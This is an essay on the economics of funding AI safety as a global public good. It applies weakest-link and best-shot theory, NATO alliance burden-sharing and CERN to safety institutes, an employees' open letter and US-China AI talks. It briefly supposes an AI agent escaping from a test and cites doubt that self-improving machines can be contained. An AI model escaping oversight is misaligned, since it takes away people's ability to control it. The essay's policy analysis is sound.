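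A treasury that counts only its own residents' gains will turn down research that would be well worth the money to the world. If a country receives a share s of the world's benefit B from a project that costs C, it gains by paying alone only when

s × B > C.

A country that receives a quarter of the benefit would therefore pay only for research worth more than $4 to the world for each $1 spent, while one that receives 3% would require more than $33.

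A large country may still fund the most valuable projects alone. Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power might enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still make other countries safer, though great powers acting separately could also worsen a race between them.

### Best efforts, total effort and weakest links

Whether one country's money is enough depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally added up everyone's contributions to a public good, and described two other rules. If countries contribute x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the supply X under each rule is

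- total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best effort: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good, because the water comes in at the lowest point.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five types in his book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, summarised the book in an essay. Barrett added goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and goods they supply by all doing the same thing, such as using one standard of time. The table gives an AI example of each type.

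| Type | AI example | Do countries need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | A working alignment method | Yes, if they supply it together | Not normally |
| Total effort | Testing many AI systems | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Weakest link | Every developer using the method | Sometimes | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
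| Mutual restraint | No country racing ahead with unsafe AI | No | Yes |
| Coordination | One format for test results | No | No, but enough countries must join |

Suppose three countries each fund a team to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons. Attackers would have to spend $10,000 to break one team's defence, $50,000 to break another's and $200,000 to break the best. If the teams publish their work, every developer can use the best defence. A further grant to the leading team might raise the cost of an attack to $1 million, and the other two countries would benefit without spending more.

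Suppose ten developers offer powerful chatbots. Nine adopt the $1 million defence, but the tenth keeps one that costs $300 to break, slightly more than FAR.AI's figure for two real models. An attacker will choose the tenth chatbot, so an attack costs only $300. If governments spend another $100 million on research and the other nine defences now cost $10 million to break, an attack will still cost $300. Money could help if the tenth developer lacked the staff to install a better defence, but more research would make no difference if it refused to install one.

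In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted and confirmed in experiments that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-effort goods. Someone who skimps on a weakest-link good also gets less of it, whereas everyone can hope that somebody else will provide a best-effort good. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer may earn enough from an early release to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

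### An early attempt to classify AI safety

An AI Impacts essay applied Barrett's types to "friendly AI", meaning AI far more capable than people that is safe and benefits all of humanity. The essay assumed that governments would lead its development, though it acknowledged that companies were leading at the time. It classed solving the technical problem of controlling such a system, taken alone, as a best-effort good, like defending the Earth from asteroids. It argued that self-interest would probably lead some country to try seriously to solve the problem, provided there was no race.

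The political problem looked harder. A government that controlled such a system might use it only for its own people or political allies, and preventing this would require restraint from every country able to build one. Fear of a rival's advantage could also start a race in which governments neglected safety to save time. AI Impacts thought a world government was unlikely to arrive soon enough, and looked instead to a treaty or a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

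The essay was probably right about inventing a control method. It also called for the treaty or taboo to make every country able to build such AI adopt proper safety measures. That is a weakest-link problem, because one country that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. A taboo on unsafe AI would be harder to maintain than the nuclear one, because nobody can hide a nuclear attack, while a dangerous training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

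### Why large allies pay more

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones did. In their model, each country considers what its allies provide before deciding how much defence to buy. Free protection from an ally is like extra income, most of which the country can spend on other things.

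Suppose a large country and a small one can buy defence in blocks of $10 million, and each block is worth twice as much to the large country.

| Block | Worth to the large country | Worth to the small country | Combined worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| 2 | $24 million | $12 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $18 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $6 million | $18 million |
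| 5 | $8 million | $4 million | $12 million |

Without an alliance, the large country would buy four blocks of defence and the small one two. As allies they still have only four, because the large country buys all four and neither will pay for a fifth, even though a fifth would be worth more to the two together than it costs. The large country pays the whole bill but gets only two-thirds of the benefit. In practice the small country would probably spend part of its savings on defence, so the split would be less extreme.

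Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between a country's economic size and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and much of its military spending probably served that war rather than the alliance.

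In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of NATO members' combined income and did 74% of their military spending, but paid only 37% of the cost of the alliance's shared supply depots and pipelines. The members had negotiated a fixed percentage for each country, so none had to pay the full cost of an addition. The facilities were also in Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, which gave smaller members another reason to contribute.

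### Britain's larger budget

The British institute's budget is about eight times that of the US center, although the American economy is several times larger than Britain's. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns everything a country contributes. American companies, donors and other federal agencies also pay for safety research. The companies don't publish comparable figures, but the United States probably spends more than Britain in total.

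Britain may also gain benefits that other countries don't share. Sandler's *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993) surveyed later models in which military spending produces private benefits for a country as well as shared ones. The institute gives British ministers advice, early access to some AI models and influence abroad. Its $80 million bill is small for a government, and Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that a small country could gain prestige cheaply by paying a large share of a small bill.

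Another possible reply is that Britain values AI safety more. Olson and Zeckhauser used "larger" to describe an ally that places a higher value on the shared good, which need not be the one with the bigger economy. But if Britain's spending is the only evidence of how much it values safety, no budget could contradict the theory. The two institutes are therefore weak evidence for or against it, though they do count against the simpler idea that the biggest economy will always pay the most for public testing.

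### Joint funds, networks and a shared laboratory

A joint fund suits best-effort research, and the Alignment Project already combines money from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies. Each government can still give less when the others give more. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a remedy from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which countries fix the percentage each will pay before they decide the total. A country with a 10% share would then get $10 of research for every $1 it spent. If it also received 10% of the benefit, it would support any project worth more to the group than it cost. The governments would still have to agree on the percentages, and each would have a reason to understate how much it benefits.

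Testing many systems is better suited to a network of national institutes. Nine countries, including Britain and the United States but not China, started one with the European Union in San Francisco in November 2024. In one exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Sharing this work is useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages, and no single institute is likely to have speakers of them all.

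The network can't make a developer fix what the tests find. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Compulsory rules suit the weakest-link problem better than another research fund, but only if they bind the countries where the leading developers work.

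CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared laboratory. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Its founding treaty bans military work and requires it to publish its results. Zazoom Social News' *Una proposta innovativa* (2026) reports that a Nobel laureate has proposed a European CERN for AI. Fixed contributions would prevent much of the free riding among members, as they did with NATO's pipelines.

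The comparison with CERN has other weaknesses. Particle physicists needed a machine that no company wanted to build, whereas AI companies already have more computing power than a laboratory could buy with CERN's annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs. If an international laboratory trained its own frontier models, it might also join the race to build more powerful AI. It would do better to give scientists from all its member countries a secure place to examine the companies' models. It would need the companies' cooperation, and it would have to exempt dangerous findings from CERN's rule that results must be published.

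### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

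The workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan explains that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want a neutral way to check that everyone is slowing down at the same time.

The tools and the slowdown are different kinds of good. A device that proves which model a data centre is running would be a best-effort good, so one country could pay to invent it and then share the design. The United States is the obvious candidate because it has most of the leading companies and could recover the cost through a levy on them. A slowdown would require mutual restraint. Barrett thought this kind of good needed no cost sharing but was hard to enforce. thezvi notes that SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, was missing from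 the signatories. If one leading developer refused to slow down, the others would have less reason to do so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He doubted that security measures could contain self-improving machines. If he is right, tools for verifying a halt would be worth much more than tools for managing a gradual slowdown.

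### The dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers without waiting for every other country. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, the White House announced further talks and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

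Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also include an exchange of testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither country committed to slowing AI development. At the meeting they agreed on "minimum guardrails", although the United States had just tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, BigGo Finance, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

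The steps they have announced are mostly promises to talk and to warn each other, and none of them funds research. They could still be useful. A prompt warning that an AI agent had escaped from a test would help the country that received it, though the country where it happened might prefer to hide its mistake. Exchanging test methods is easier because it mainly requires coordination. Each government could pay its own institute to run the same tests on its own country's models and share the results, without sending money abroad or revealing any model's weights.
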